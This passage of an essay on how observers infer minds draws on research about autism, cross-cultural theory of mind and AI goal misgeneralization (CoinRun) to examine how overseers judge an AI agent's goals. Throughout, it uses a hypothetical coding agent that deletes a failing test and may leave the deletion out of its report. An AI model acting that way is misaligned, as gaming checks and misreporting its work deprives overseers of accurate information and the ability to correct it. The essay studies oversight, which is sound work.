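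The mixed chains did no worse than the others. The story results were about 8 times as likely if the type of chain made no difference as if it did, and the factual passage results were 125 times as likely. Telling people whether the others in their chain were autistic had a negligible effect on how much they passed on. The autistic chains lost details of the story slightly faster than the non-autistic ones, which nobody had predicted. People in non-autistic chains reported better rapport than people in mixed chains, but people in autistic chains did not.

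Crompton and colleagues suggest that the people in this more varied group differed in many other ways, such as age and ethnicity, which may have hidden the effect of being autistic or not. The autistic participants were also younger than in the first study, and may have put more effort into "masking", or hiding their autistic traits. Both are possible, but the simplest explanation is that the effect in the first study was a fluke or came from the way its chains began.

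The failed replication removes the main evidence that autistic and non-autistic people have special trouble exchanging plain information with each other. It does not undermine the experiments with faces and triangles, because retelling a story about a bear requires people to listen, remember and speak clearly, but hardly requires them to work out what the teller wants or feels.

### Is the theory too vague?

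Livingston, Hargitai and Shah (2024), in *The double empathy problem*, argue that double empathy theory has a weak "derivation chain", the steps from a theory's concepts, through measurements, to predictions that data could contradict. They think researchers have confused double empathy with many other things, and they warn against using the idea in clinics until it is clearer. In a popular article for The Conversation, *Do we have more empathy for people who are similar to us?*, they add that many supposed tests of double empathy do not measure empathy. By empathy they mean feeling what another person feels, rather than understanding what that person thinks.

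The complaint is fair, because the studies used different tasks. Sheppard's viewers identified events, Edey's matched movements to words, and Crompton's participants remembered stories. Of these researchers, only Cheang and colleagues asked viewers what they felt. Someone could do well on one of these tasks and badly on another, and the term "double empathy" does not specify which tasks' scores should be correlated.

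*In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis* (Bollen and van Grunsven, 2025) replies that the critics apply a double standard. A review by Bollen found 31 conceptions of empathy in autism research, so the older view that autistic people lack empathy is at least as vague as the newer one. Its measurements are no better, because questionnaires may count people as unempathetic for not showing empathy in the usual non-autistic ways. This weakens the older view without giving the newer one more support. Bollen and van Grunsven also argue that the older view has done autistic people serious harm, and that this should decide between the two views if the evidence for both is equally poor. That is a reason to be cautious about calling people unempathetic, but it doesn't help predict who will understand whom.

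Proponents of the theory argue that autistic people can be expected to have some difficulty understanding each other, as some studies have found, because they grow up among non-autistic people, learn to mask and get little practice with one another. This may well be true, but if researchers count success between autistic people as support for the theory and attribute every failure to masking, no result could count against it. To test the explanation, they would have to measure masking separately, as Crompton and colleagues recommend, and show that pairs who mask less understand each other better.

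The argument is mostly about how well autistic people read each other. Bollen and van Grunsven note that their critics accept the other half of the theory, that non-autistic people struggle to empathise with autistic people. It is less clear how much this matters outside the laboratory. The critics say there is no reliable evidence that health professionals are generally unable to understand patients who have social difficulties.

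### Mistaking a different manner for bad intent

Outside the laboratory, people who misread a face also draw conclusions about the person's character. Autistic adults report that others think they are dishonest when their facial expression does not seem to match their words (de Marchena, Cuneo and colleagues, 2025, *Communication in Autistic Adults*). Autistic people often consider it polite to ask questions to check that they have understood, but non-autistic people may take the same questions as rude or as a challenge to authority.

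People can also mistake an unfamiliar way of caring for a lack of feeling. Mindwise's *The double empathy problem gives autistic people a voice* gives the example of someone in distress who receives practical advice instead of a hug. The advice may seem cold, though an autistic person may have offered it out of concern. Mindwise also reports a 2018 study by Brett Heasman and Alex Gillespie in which non-autistic people typically attributed communication problems to their autistic relative. So even people who know someone well may blame that person for a misunderstanding they both contributed to.

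Much of the bad impression autistic people make comes from their manner. *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem* (Jones, Botha and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which people formed worse first impressions of autistic adults, but not when they only read transcripts of what the adults had said. It also cites evidence that observers in criminal justice settings have wrongly seen autistic people as deceptive. In the paper's own experiment, 102 non-autistic students watched five-minute conversations between strangers without knowing who was autistic. They rated conversations between an autistic and a non-autistic person as less smooth than those between two non-autistic people (4.6 against 5.1 on an eight-point scale). The students noticed a small difference, but their smoothness ratings don't show what caused it.

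### What carries over to AI

The comparison with AI concerns the observer's mistakes and does not liken autistic people to machines. Observers learn from the people around them what a pause, a flat tone or an omission usually means, and they may apply those lessons to a person or an AI that doesn't fit them. An overseer could make this mistake with the agent that deleted a failing test. If its report leaves out the deletion, she may suspect a cover-up, because a programmer who left it out would probably be hiding something. But the agent may leave out all deletions, even harmless ones such as temporary files. She can check its reports on other jobs. If they regularly mention harmless deletions and leave out only embarrassing ones, she has much more reason to suspect a cover-up.

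People have some idea of their limits. When Sheppard, Webb and Wilkinson surveyed 139 autistic and 209 non-autistic adults, the non-autistic people rated themselves worse at reading autistic people than at reading other non-autistic people (*d* = 0.69). This awareness could not help the viewers of the silent clips, who didn't know that anyone in them was autistic. An overseer knows that she is dealing with an AI, but she can't identify which of her interpretations to give up, or what to replace them with, just from a general sense that she may be wrong.

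Someone trying to predict an AI's goals by simulating its mind may be worse off in one respect than the viewers in these experiments. Autistic and non-autistic people share nearly all their psychology, including the same kinds of beliefs, desires and emotions, and the viewers were misled mainly by an unfamiliar way of showing them. A language model's manner can seem familiar even if the process behind it is quite unlike human thought, so the danger may be the reverse.

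The researchers could measure these errors because they could check the viewers' answers. They knew which person had been kept waiting and which word each animation was meant to convey, and the narrators could rate their own feelings. An overseer usually has no such way to check her judgment of an AI system's goal. She can ask the system, but training has shaped everything it says, including what it says about itself.

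## Reading minds across cultures

An overseer who can't directly check her judgment of an AI's goal may ask colleagues to read the same log. Their agreement will probably make her more confident, but they may be repeating her mistake if they learned the same ideas about minds as she did. The value of their agreement as evidence depends on how much of folk theory all people share and how much people learn from those around them.

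### What children learn, and in what order

Children in very different places come to understand that people can have false beliefs. For *Synchrony in the onset of mental state reasoning* (2005), Callaghan, Rochat and colleagues gave the same false-belief task to children in Canada, India, Peru, Samoa and Thailand. In every country, children began to pass at about five. Earlier comparisons had produced mixed results, possibly because researchers used different methods in different cultures.

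However, the Samoan result is in doubt. *Synchrony in the onset of mental state understanding across cultures* describes two studies of more than 300 Samoan children. In the first, no age group below eight had a majority who passed, and a third of the 10- to 13-year-olds still failed. The second study used a different translation and had similar results, so the wording of one translation probably doesn't explain the failures.

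A child can also fail such a task without misunderstanding minds. In the 1970s an anthropologist gave adults in a Melanesian village some reasoning tests that Western schoolchildren pass, such as judging whether the amount of water changes when someone pours it into a wider glass. Most of the villagers failed, and he concluded that they reasoned like Western preschoolers. Luhrmann (2021), in *Mind*, an encyclopedia entry on how cultures understand mental life, suggests instead that such tests rely on assumptions about what it means when an adult asks a child a question. People who don't share those assumptions may be answering a different question from the one the researcher meant.

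Understanding false beliefs is also only one of several steps. In 2004 the psychologists Henry Wellman and David Liu published five tasks. These test whether a child understands that people can want different things, that they can hold different opinions about the same situation, that someone who hasn't looked in a box doesn't know what is in it, that a person can believe something false, and that a person can hide a feeling. Children in the United States and Australia usually master the tasks in that order.

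In *Scaling of Theory-of-Mind Understandings in Chinese Children*, Wellman and colleagues then compared 140 children in Beijing with 135 in the United States and Australia. Children in both groups developed these understandings in largely the same order, but the Beijing children understood that a person can lack knowledge before they understood that opinions differ. Shahaeian, Peterson and colleagues (2011) found that 58 Iranian children aged three to six followed the same order as the Beijing children. The Iranian children did as well overall as 77 Australian children, so they weren't developing more slowly.

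Psychologists suspect that the order reflects what adults talk about. Chinese parents tend to talk to their children about what people know, and American parents about what people think. If this is right, children learn at least part of their folk theory from the people around them. Nearly all adults know that people can be ignorant and can disagree, so the order alone shouldn't mislead an overseer, but other local ideas about minds last into adulthood.

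### Doctrines that other minds cannot be known

In many South Pacific societies, people say that nobody can know what another person is thinking or intending. *Introduction: Cultural and Linguistic Anthropology and the Opacity of Other Minds* (Robbins and Rumsey, 2008) gave anthropologists a name for this idea, and Luhrmann calls such statements "opacity doctrines". She describes anthropologists who asked whether an absent woman was walking to the store or visiting her parents, and were told that only the woman knew.

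Anthropologists disagree about whether the doctrine affects only what people say or also how they think. People who hold it may work out each other's intentions as readily as anyone else but consider it impolite or wrong to discuss them. Or growing up with the doctrine may make people less inclined, or even less able, to work out intentions.

Children's test results don't clearly support either side. According to Luhrmann, children in societies that value opacity pass false-belief tasks later than American children, and some adults in the South Pacific never pass. But the task requires them to say what somebody else thinks, which the doctrine discourages. The same children learn much sooner than American children that people can have feelings that don't show on their faces. They could hardly learn this without thinking about other minds, so the doctrine probably doesn't stop mindreading altogether.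 Researchers could learn more by testing whether people act on what they think others intend, even when they refuse to discuss it, for instance by hiding food from a neighbour they would never call a thief.

Americans, by contrast, generally think it appropriate, even healthy, to ask what other people are thinking. Luhrmann argues that this attitude is unusual among the world's cultures. An overseer who shares it may see that an agent deleted a test and settle on one motive, even though the log is consistent with several. Someone brought up with an opacity doctrine might be slower to do so. But refusing to guess doesn't help an overseer predict what the agent will do next.

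### Reading people from another culture

There is some evidence that people read members of their own culture best. In 2010 Reginald Adams and colleagues showed Japanese and white American participants photographs of eyes and asked what mental state each pair expressed. Both groups did better with eyes from their own culture. However, the designers of the original eyes test chose the correct answers partly by agreement among judges. On a test like that, some of the advantage may come from sharing the judges' conventions rather than detecting what the person in the photograph felt.

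People may also think outsiders have simpler inner lives. In a 2002 study by Paladino and colleagues, adults from two European countries attributed complex emotions such as guilt more readily to people with Spanish or Belgian names than to people with North African names. The participants may just have been repeating a stereotype, though, since a name doesn't show what a person is thinking or feeling.

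Cultures may also differ in how well people allow for someone else's point of view. In 2007 Shali Wu and Boaz Keysar tested this with a task like Keysar's earlier one with the vase. Live Science's *Study: Americans Don't Understand Others* describes a simple version, in which a piece of cardboard hid one of two blocks from a "director" who asked the participant to move a block. Most of the 20 American participants were unsure which block to move, while most of the 20 Chinese participants were not.

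This fits a theory that people in East Asia define themselves more by their relationships and so give priority to what others need and know. *Perspective taking across cultures* (Wang, Tseng and colleagues, 2019) points out that, if the theory is right, East Asian listeners' own view should interfere little or not at all. But *How culture influences perspective taking* (Wu, Barr and colleagues, 2013) found that in the first moments after each instruction, the Chinese participants' own view interfered just as much as the Americans' did. The difference was that the Chinese participants were better at correcting for it afterwards. Keysar and colleagues had found the same difference between adults and children.

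Even the difference in correction may not hold generally. Wang and colleagues tested 62 Taiwanese and British adults and found that participants' own views interfered to a similar degree in both groups. Together, the experiments suggest that people in both regions start from their own view, and that an overseer's nationality does little to predict whether she will do so.

### How much intention matters

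People who agree about what someone intended may disagree about how much it matters. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) presented short stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were traditional small-scale societies, ranging from hunter-gatherers to herders and small farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine.

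In each story, someone struck another person, poisoned a village well, took a bag or broke a food taboo. Some versions described the act as deliberate or gave the person a motive for it. Others described it as an accident or gave the person a reason not to do it. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the person's reputation.

Across all ten societies, people had about five times the odds of judging an act one point more harshly on a five-point scale if it was deliberate or motivated. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. Among the Himba, who herd cattle in Namibia, and on the Fijian island of Yasawa, intention made no significant difference overall. Intention multiplied the odds of a harsher judgment by 20 for theft (the act societies disagreed about most) and by 7 for poisoning, but only by about 1.5 for breaking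 a food taboo.

The societies agreed more about some excuses. People in all ten were more lenient when the attacker was defending himself or had to strike someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire. In Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, people were also much more lenient if he was insane or had mistaken a playful fight for a real one. On Yasawa, neither excuse made a difference. People in all ten societies were no more lenient when the attacker sincerely thought it was good to toughen up a weak person by hitting him.

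Anthropologists have reported opacity doctrines in the part of the Pacific where Yasawa lies, and these might explain why intention counted for so little there. But Barrett and colleagues did not design the study to explain the differences, and they offer this explanation and others only as conjectures. With about 30 people per society, the results for any one place are uncertain. The anthropologist Dan Sperber, in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, argues that the study has serious theoretical and methodological weaknesses.

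Even if the results are right, they are about blame more than mindreading. Many of the stories stated that the act was an accident, so participants didn't have to work that out. Someone on Yasawa may have understood that a man took the wrong bag by mistake and still thought he deserved punishment. People in Los Angeles sometimes judge this way too, for example when a driver who didn't mean to speed still gets a fine.

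Large industrial societies also differ from one another. Barrett and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which intentions affected the judgments of Japanese participants less than those of urban Americans. Two overseers could therefore agree that the agent deleted the test by mistake but disagree about whether to keep using the agent. If they report only that it "behaved badly", nobody can tell whether they are judging its intention or the damage it did, so it would help to ask about the two separately.

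### How people in different countries see AI

People in different countries also form different impressions of the same AI system. For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries chat for about four minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Participants then rated it from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike). The average was 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

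When the researchers asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% of participants mentioned the flow of the conversation, 23% mentioned the chatbot's response speed, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. People were judging mostly by how the chatbot conversed. In a second experiment with 2,400 people, the researchers made the chatbot warmer and more informal, and varied its response speed as a person would. These changes clearly raised its rating for human-likeness in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan.

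The low Japanese ratings show the risk of guessing from cultural stereotypes. Researchers have often expected people in Japan to see more mind in machines because some Japanese religious traditions attribute spirits to objects. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) cites several studies in which people from countries such as China and Japan attributed more mind to technology than people from Western countries did. But *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* cautions that such comparisons do not always generalise.

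A person can find a chatbot humanlike without having a view on what it wants, so these ratings don't show how people in different countries would interpret the deleted test. Ratings of consciousness don't show this either, though they also varied between countries when *Cross-cultural perceptions of AI* surveyed 2,470 people in Australia, India, South Africa, the UK and the United States. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2023) is more relevant because it asked people in the United States, Japan and Germany about an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Participants were quite willing to hold the weapon morally responsible, but the Yasawa results suggest that people can blame an agent without attributing an intention to it.

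### What agreement among overseers is worth

None of these experiments tested people who oversee AI systems for a living. It is plausible that overseers' judgments also depend partly on their culture, because they learn what an act reveals about intention the same way everyone else does. If so, agreement among overseers from one background is weak evidence that they are right.

Agreement between overseers can be weak evidence that they are right. Suppose five overseers must decide whether the agent deleted the test by mistake or to hide a failure, and each is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they are right about 99% of the time when all five agree. But if all five rely on the same rule, such as that only the guilty remove evidence, they will always agree and still be right only 70% of the time. Real overseers probably fall between these two cases.

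A company could recruit overseers from several countries. Where their ideas about minds differ, they may disagree about an AI's goals, which would show that someone is relying on a doubtful rule but not who. A mixed group also wouldn't expose a mistake that people everywhere make, such as judging AI agents by a rule that holds only for humans.

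## A game-playing agent that seemed to want a coin

Almost any group of observers watching an AI agent train in a simple video game called CoinRun would have agreed about its goal, and they would have been wrong. The game comes from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with enemies and obstacles in between. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and only collecting the coin earns a reward.

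In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on this game by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever actions lead to reward. The agent was a neural network whose only input was the picture on the screen. It trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, which were too varied for it to succeed by memorising a route, and it learned to reach the coin reliably. An observer using folk theory would say that the agent wanted the coin, and so would an observer using simulation, because a human player would be after the coin too.

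### Moving the coin

In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then put it in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Counting coins would not have made this obvious, because an agent that wants the coin can also fail to reach it. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that only moved right, choosing at random between running and jumping, collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small lead probably came from avoiding monsters and lava better. In one level it reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin in plain view behind the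 agent.

The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end rather than just going right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. It reached this wall 114 times and continued through it every time.

The network also had a critic, which estimated how much reward was coming and helped to train the part that chose the moves. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. Yet the part that chose the moves sent the agent straight through the wall. Under folk theory, what an agent does should at least roughly match what it values, so few observers would have guessed this mismatch.

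### Goal misgeneralisation

Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. In new conditions, the agent remains competent but pursues a goal other than the one its developers rewarded. This requires a second goal that earned the same reward as the intended one in training but leads to different behaviour later. In CoinRun, going right led to the coin during training, but not once researchers had moved it.

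An agent can also fail in new conditions by becoming incompetent, for instance by wandering at random. To tell the two failures apart, Langosco and colleagues compare how likely the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal and if it were following a fixed rule that picks each move from what the agent sees. In a test on a small grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that the agent was pursuing a goal when its path led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, and 0.07 when its path mostly wandered.

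The same thing happened in other games. In one, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for.

Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is correct, as it was in CoinRun. The agent that deleted a failing test may be a different case. If its training rewarded only passing tests, the reward was at fault, because deleting a test earned a reward that it shouldn't have. But if reviewers rewarded only real repairs, and the tests happened to pass whenever a repair was real, the agent could have learned to make the tests pass, just as the CoinRun agent learned to go right.

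More varied training helps. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go to the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins wherever they were. Developers can also concentrate training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent that fully succeeded at this kind of training would not misgeneralise in this way. In the paper's experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than ordinary training but did not always produce such an agent.

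### Inverse planning

Observers of the training levels had no reason to doubt that the agent wanted the coin, and a formula shows why watching more levels would not have helped. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, put into a formula the idea, familiar from Gordon, that people infer goals by running planning in reverse. With the planner written out, it is:

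P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, planner) × P(goal)

The left side is the probability that the agent has a certain goal, given what it did. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer calculates the right side for every goal she is considering, then scales the results so they add up to 1. The first term on the right is how likely the actions would be if an agent with that planner had that goal. The second, called the prior, is how likely the goal seemed before the agent did anything.

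An observer who simulates takes the first term from her own planner and the second from her own sense of what is worth wanting.

Baker and colleagues tested their proposal on 16 people, who watched dots move through simple mazes towards one of three marked places. Partway along each path, they rated how likely each place was to be the dot's goal. While the path was the shortest route to two of the places, participants rated those two about equally. Once the dot turned towards one of them, they quickly became confident that it was the goal. If the dot went around a wall that had a gap in it, they thought it was less likely to be heading for a place it could have reached faster through the gap.

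The best version of the model assumed that agents usually take efficient routes and occasionally change their goals. Its predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. A much cruder rule, that the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards, scored 0.96, so most of the mazes did not distinguish between the two. The best version did clearly better when the dot's earlier path mattered.

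The experimenters had told participants that the dots were members of an intelligent alien species, but participants still judged them by the routes a sensible human would take. In a second experiment, the instructions added that scientists were not sure how the aliens decided where to go. The model then fitted people's answers best if it assumed that they expected more random movement, though this may be because the task was also harder. Both experiments tested only whether the model matched people's judgments. There were no real aliens, so the experiments don't show whether people would have been right about them.

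### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose an overseer watches the CoinRun agent in training and considers two possible goals, getting the coin and going right. She starts out 95% sure that it wants the coin, because that is what she would want. Both goals predict the same behaviour in every training level, so the first term of the formula is the same for both, and she stays 95% sure however many levels she watches.

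Then the coin moves, and the agent runs past it. Suppose an agent that wants the coin would do this 5% of the time, and an agent that wants to go right would do it 90% of the time. The right side of the formula is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for wanting the coin and 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for wanting to go right. The probability that the agent wants the coin falls from 95% to 0.0475 / (0.0475 + 0.045), or about 51%. If the overseer had started at 50%, the probability would have fallen to about 5%.

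Her initial confidence that the agent wanted the coin came from her own prior rather than from the agent, and it led her to predict wrongly. Before the coin moved, she would have put the chance of the agent running past it at only about 9%. Seeing this happen once left her undecided, and she would have to see it again for her confidence to fall to about 6%.

The result also depends on what she assumes about the planner. Suppose she sees only whether the agent collected the coin, not how it moved. Armstrong and colleagues trained another agent that did pursue moved coins, and it still missed 28% of them, while the program that just moved right missed about 45%. Given these rates, one missed coin would lower her confidence that the agent wants the coin only from 95% to about 92%, because she could attribute the miss to clumsiness.

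### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from planning

When an agent does something unexpected, an observer can revise her view of its goal or of how it plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that she cannot determine which to revise from behaviour alone, however much she sees. They were writing about an AI that tries to learn what humans want, but the proof applies to any agent if the observer doesn't know how rational it is.

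They describe a goal, R, as a reward for each possible action in each situation. A policy, π, is a list of what the agent does in every situation. A planner, p, turns a goal into a policy, so a planner and a goal together explain the agent's behaviour if p(R) = π. For any goal, some planner explains the agent's behaviour, because there is always one that ignores the goal and produces π.

At least four explanations therefore fit everything the CoinRun agent does:

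- It wants to go right and plans well.
- It wants to stay away from the right-hand end and always picks the worst possible move.
- It wants nothing and has a fixed response to each picture on the screen.
- It wants, at every moment, to make exactly the move that it makes.

Most people would choose the first because the others seem contrived. People usually justify such a choice with Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the goal. By this measure the second explanation is about as simple as the first, since two minus signs are enough to reverse both the goal and the planner. The third and fourth are close to the simplest possible, because any explanation has to contain enough information to produce the behaviour, and they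 contain hardly anything else.

They also conjecture that a sensible explanation of a human being would be much longer than these, because it would have to specify which of the person's actions were mistakes and how large each mistake was. This may not hold for an agent as single-minded as the one in CoinRun, where "wants to go right and plans well" is also a short explanation. Even then, simplicity is no reason to prefer that explanation to its mirror image.

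Despite this result, the observer can still predict every action, because the proof assumes that she already knows the agent's whole policy. All four explanations predict the same actions, but they differ on what would happen if the planner changed. If further training made the agent better at getting what it wants, an agent that wanted to go right would do so more efficiently, but one that had been getting every choice backwards would turn around. An overseer who has seen only some of the agent's behaviour has a more immediate problem, because explanations that fit what she has seen may give different predictions of what the agent will do next.

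### An alien who studies people

Stuart Armstrong has since imagined an intelligent alien who tries to understand humans. Her own species is sincere when it speaks in public and with strong emotion, so she wrongly assumes that humans are too, and she discounts what they say calmly in private. She finds plenty of evidence for this. For example, people praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, but they then do what the powerful ask, which seems to fit the praise better than the mockery.

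She is hard to correct. She discounts a calm, private explanation of the mistake because it was calm and private, and an emotional public speech about it sounds staged because it is.

She could make some progress by testing predictions. If people have a motive to lie about some fact, she can find out the truth and check whether their public or private statements were more accurate. This would teach her when people are honest about facts. It would help her less in learning what they want, because she has no separate record of their desires to check their statements against. Armstrong is not sure whether the problem has a solution. A few correct assumptions at the start might be enough, but his alien example shows how one wrong assumption can persist despite much careful observation.

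### What an observer can still rule out

An observer who assumes more about an agent can sometimes rule out some of its possible actions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how well an agent's past behaviour can predict what it will do in new conditions. They assume that the agent acts on an internal model of the world, that this model is right about the effects of its actions in training, and that it always picks the action it expects to score best. They also assume that the observer can see the score the agent tries to maximise. The observer doesn't know what the agent believes about causes, because different beliefs can fit the same training data.

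The main example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, and has learned exactly how well patients do on each. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a set level. Two models of cause and effect can both fit all of the AI's training data but differ on which treatment is better for these patients, and the observer can't tell which model the AI has learned.

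She can, however, calculate a limit. Take the AI's expected score for treatment A minus its expected score for treatment B, where the score is 1 if the patient is healthy and 0 otherwise. The difference must lie between −1 and 1, and if she can show that it is above zero, she knows the AI will not choose B. The lowest value it could have is:

P(that blood pressure and healthy, on A) + P(that blood pressure and not healthy, on B) − 1

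In the example, this comes to −0.4. With the treatments swapped, it is −0.8. Neither is above zero, so she can't rule out either treatment. No results from these patients could have let her do so, because only 40% of them had that blood pressure in training. Neither probability could exceed 0.4, so the total could not exceed −0.2.

Such guarantees depend heavily on how common the new condition was in training. Bellot and colleagues show that watching the agent in several environments can narrow the range. But if the observer and the agent know that something has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any action.

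The assumption about the score matters just as much. Suppose the AI is pursuing its own notion of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure in at least 90% of cases where a patient is healthy by that measure. The two limits then fall slightly, to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's notion relates to the doctors' measure, both limits fall to −1, and she can't infer anything from past behaviour about what the AI will do in the new conditions.

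CoinRun is close to this worst case. The coin was never moved in the training levels, and the observers were wrong about what the agent was pursuing. Moving the coin in 2% of levels changed the agent's behaviour a great deal, even though 2% is far too little for a guarantee of this kind. Real networks evidently learn in more regular ways than the worst case assumes, so an observer who knew those regularities could predict more than the guarantees cover.

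### Assumptions that fit an AI

People infer each other's goals and often agree about them, even though the impossibility result applies to people too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. Liu and Spelke (2016) describe one such assumption, that agents try to get as much as they can of what they want with as little effort as possible. Children reason this way by the age of five.

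When people simulate another person's mind, they get such assumptions from their own. To simulate an AI's mind they need another source, and the AI's training is a promising one.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict agents' goals from their training alone. They trained 298 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Some agents trained on one object and then on another. Each agent then chose between two objects in 276 new pairings. The choices were fairly consistent. When the researchers scored each object from some of an agent's choices, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would usually choose in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

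Brown and Young simulated the agent's training instead of its mind, so that they could predict its choices without first watching it make any. Their model has ten adjustable values in place of the agent's 4.8 million, and it changes them step by step in whatever direction would have earned more reward in training. The researchers fitted the model to agents with one stage of training, and it also predicted the choices of agents with two. The agents with two stages still valued features of the first goal they trained on, even after training on a second.

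These regularities may not carry over to other agents. Brown and Young's agents generally responded more to shape than to colour. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. Both teams used similar networks and the same training algorithm. An assumption that can fail from one maze agent to another is a poor guide to a language model until somebody has tested it there.

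A person can also supply the missing assumption directly. To train their agent to pursue moved coins, Armstrong and colleagues first had it explore 50 levels with moved coins and no reward. Their proprietary algorithm then produced two goals that fitted the earlier training, and a person chose between them by looking at one picture of each. That single choice was enough to give the agent the goal of reaching the coin, but it did not reveal what the original agent had been pursuing.

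Looking inside the network doesn't remove the need for assumptions either. Even though the developers of the CoinRun agent knew what the critic was for, anyone who read the agent's goal from it would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

The overseer of the test-deleting agent could check its training record for other goals that would have earned the same reward. If every real repair made the tests pass, she should assign a substantial prior to the goal "make the tests pass", even if she can't imagine a programmer who wants only that. She would then know to design an experiment that distinguishes this goal from repairing the code, and she would need less evidence to change her mind.

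## Guessing what an AI can do from what people find hard

An agent may delete a failing test because it can't repair the program or because it doesn't care about repairing it. To tell which, the overseer needs to know what the agent could have done instead. If she overestimates its ability, she will take a failure as a sign that it didn't want to succeed. If she underestimates it, she may excuse a failure it could have avoided, or assume that a success took great determination.

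An overseer can judge a person's ability partly by which tasks he can do, because someone who can do a hard task can usually do easier ones of the same kind. A programmer who can redesign a database can also correct a misspelt variable, so if he leaves one in, he was probably careless or not trying. AI systems break this rule often enough that researchers speak of a "jagged frontier", because the systems fail at some things people find easy and succeed at others people find hard. An overseer who applies the rule to an AI without checking is projecting a human pattern of abilities onto it.

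### School maths problems

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people mistakenly judge what an AI can do by what people find hard. They took 414 multiple-choice maths problems from international school tests, from fourth grade to high school, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. In 2023 they gave the same problems to ChatGPT 3.5. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, but it failed about one problem in five at every level of difficulty. A problem's difficulty for people was therefore almost no help in predicting whether ChatGPT would solve it.

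Next, 222 participants predicted how a randomly chosen person had done, and 911 others predicted how ChatGPT had done. Each participant tried ten problems and gave the percentage chance that the person or ChatGPT had answered each one correctly. Participants were paid a small amount for accuracy. When the share of people who failed a problem rose by 10 percentage points, predictions fell by about 6.5 points for the person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones, giving it about a 90% chance on the easiest and 65% on the hardest.

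Predictions may have dropped less for ChatGPT because participants only partly believed that human difficulty mattered to it, or because they imagined somebody very good at maths. The second explanation fits the predictions of the tenth of participants who thought most highly of the people they were judging, which fell by almost as little (3.5 points). Those who judged ChatGPT had also just tried the problems themselves, so part of their mistake may have been an ordinary egocentric error.

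### Why easy failures and hard successes seem so revealing

Dreyfuss and Raux explain these predictions with a model like the ones examiners use to grade standardised tests. In this model, everyone has one level of ability, every problem has one level of difficulty, and the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty.

Suppose a strong student solves 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 80% and 10%. The weak student is ten times as likely to fail an easy problem (20% against 2%), but only about twice as likely to fail a hard one (90% against 40%). The strong student is six times as likely to solve a hard problem, but only slightly more likely to solve an easy one. So if a teacher doesn't know which of the two a student is, she learns most from seeing the student fail an easy problem or solve a hard one.

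People go wrong when they read an AI's results in the same way. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that an observer attributes to a task as:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI

The symbol λ stands for the degree of projection, from 0 for an observer who ignores how hard people find a problem to 1 for one who relies on it completely. An observer with a high λ will think that failure on an easy problem reveals a lot about the AI. For ChatGPT 3.5, such a failure revealed no more than failure on a hard problem, because the model failed easy and hard problems about equally often.

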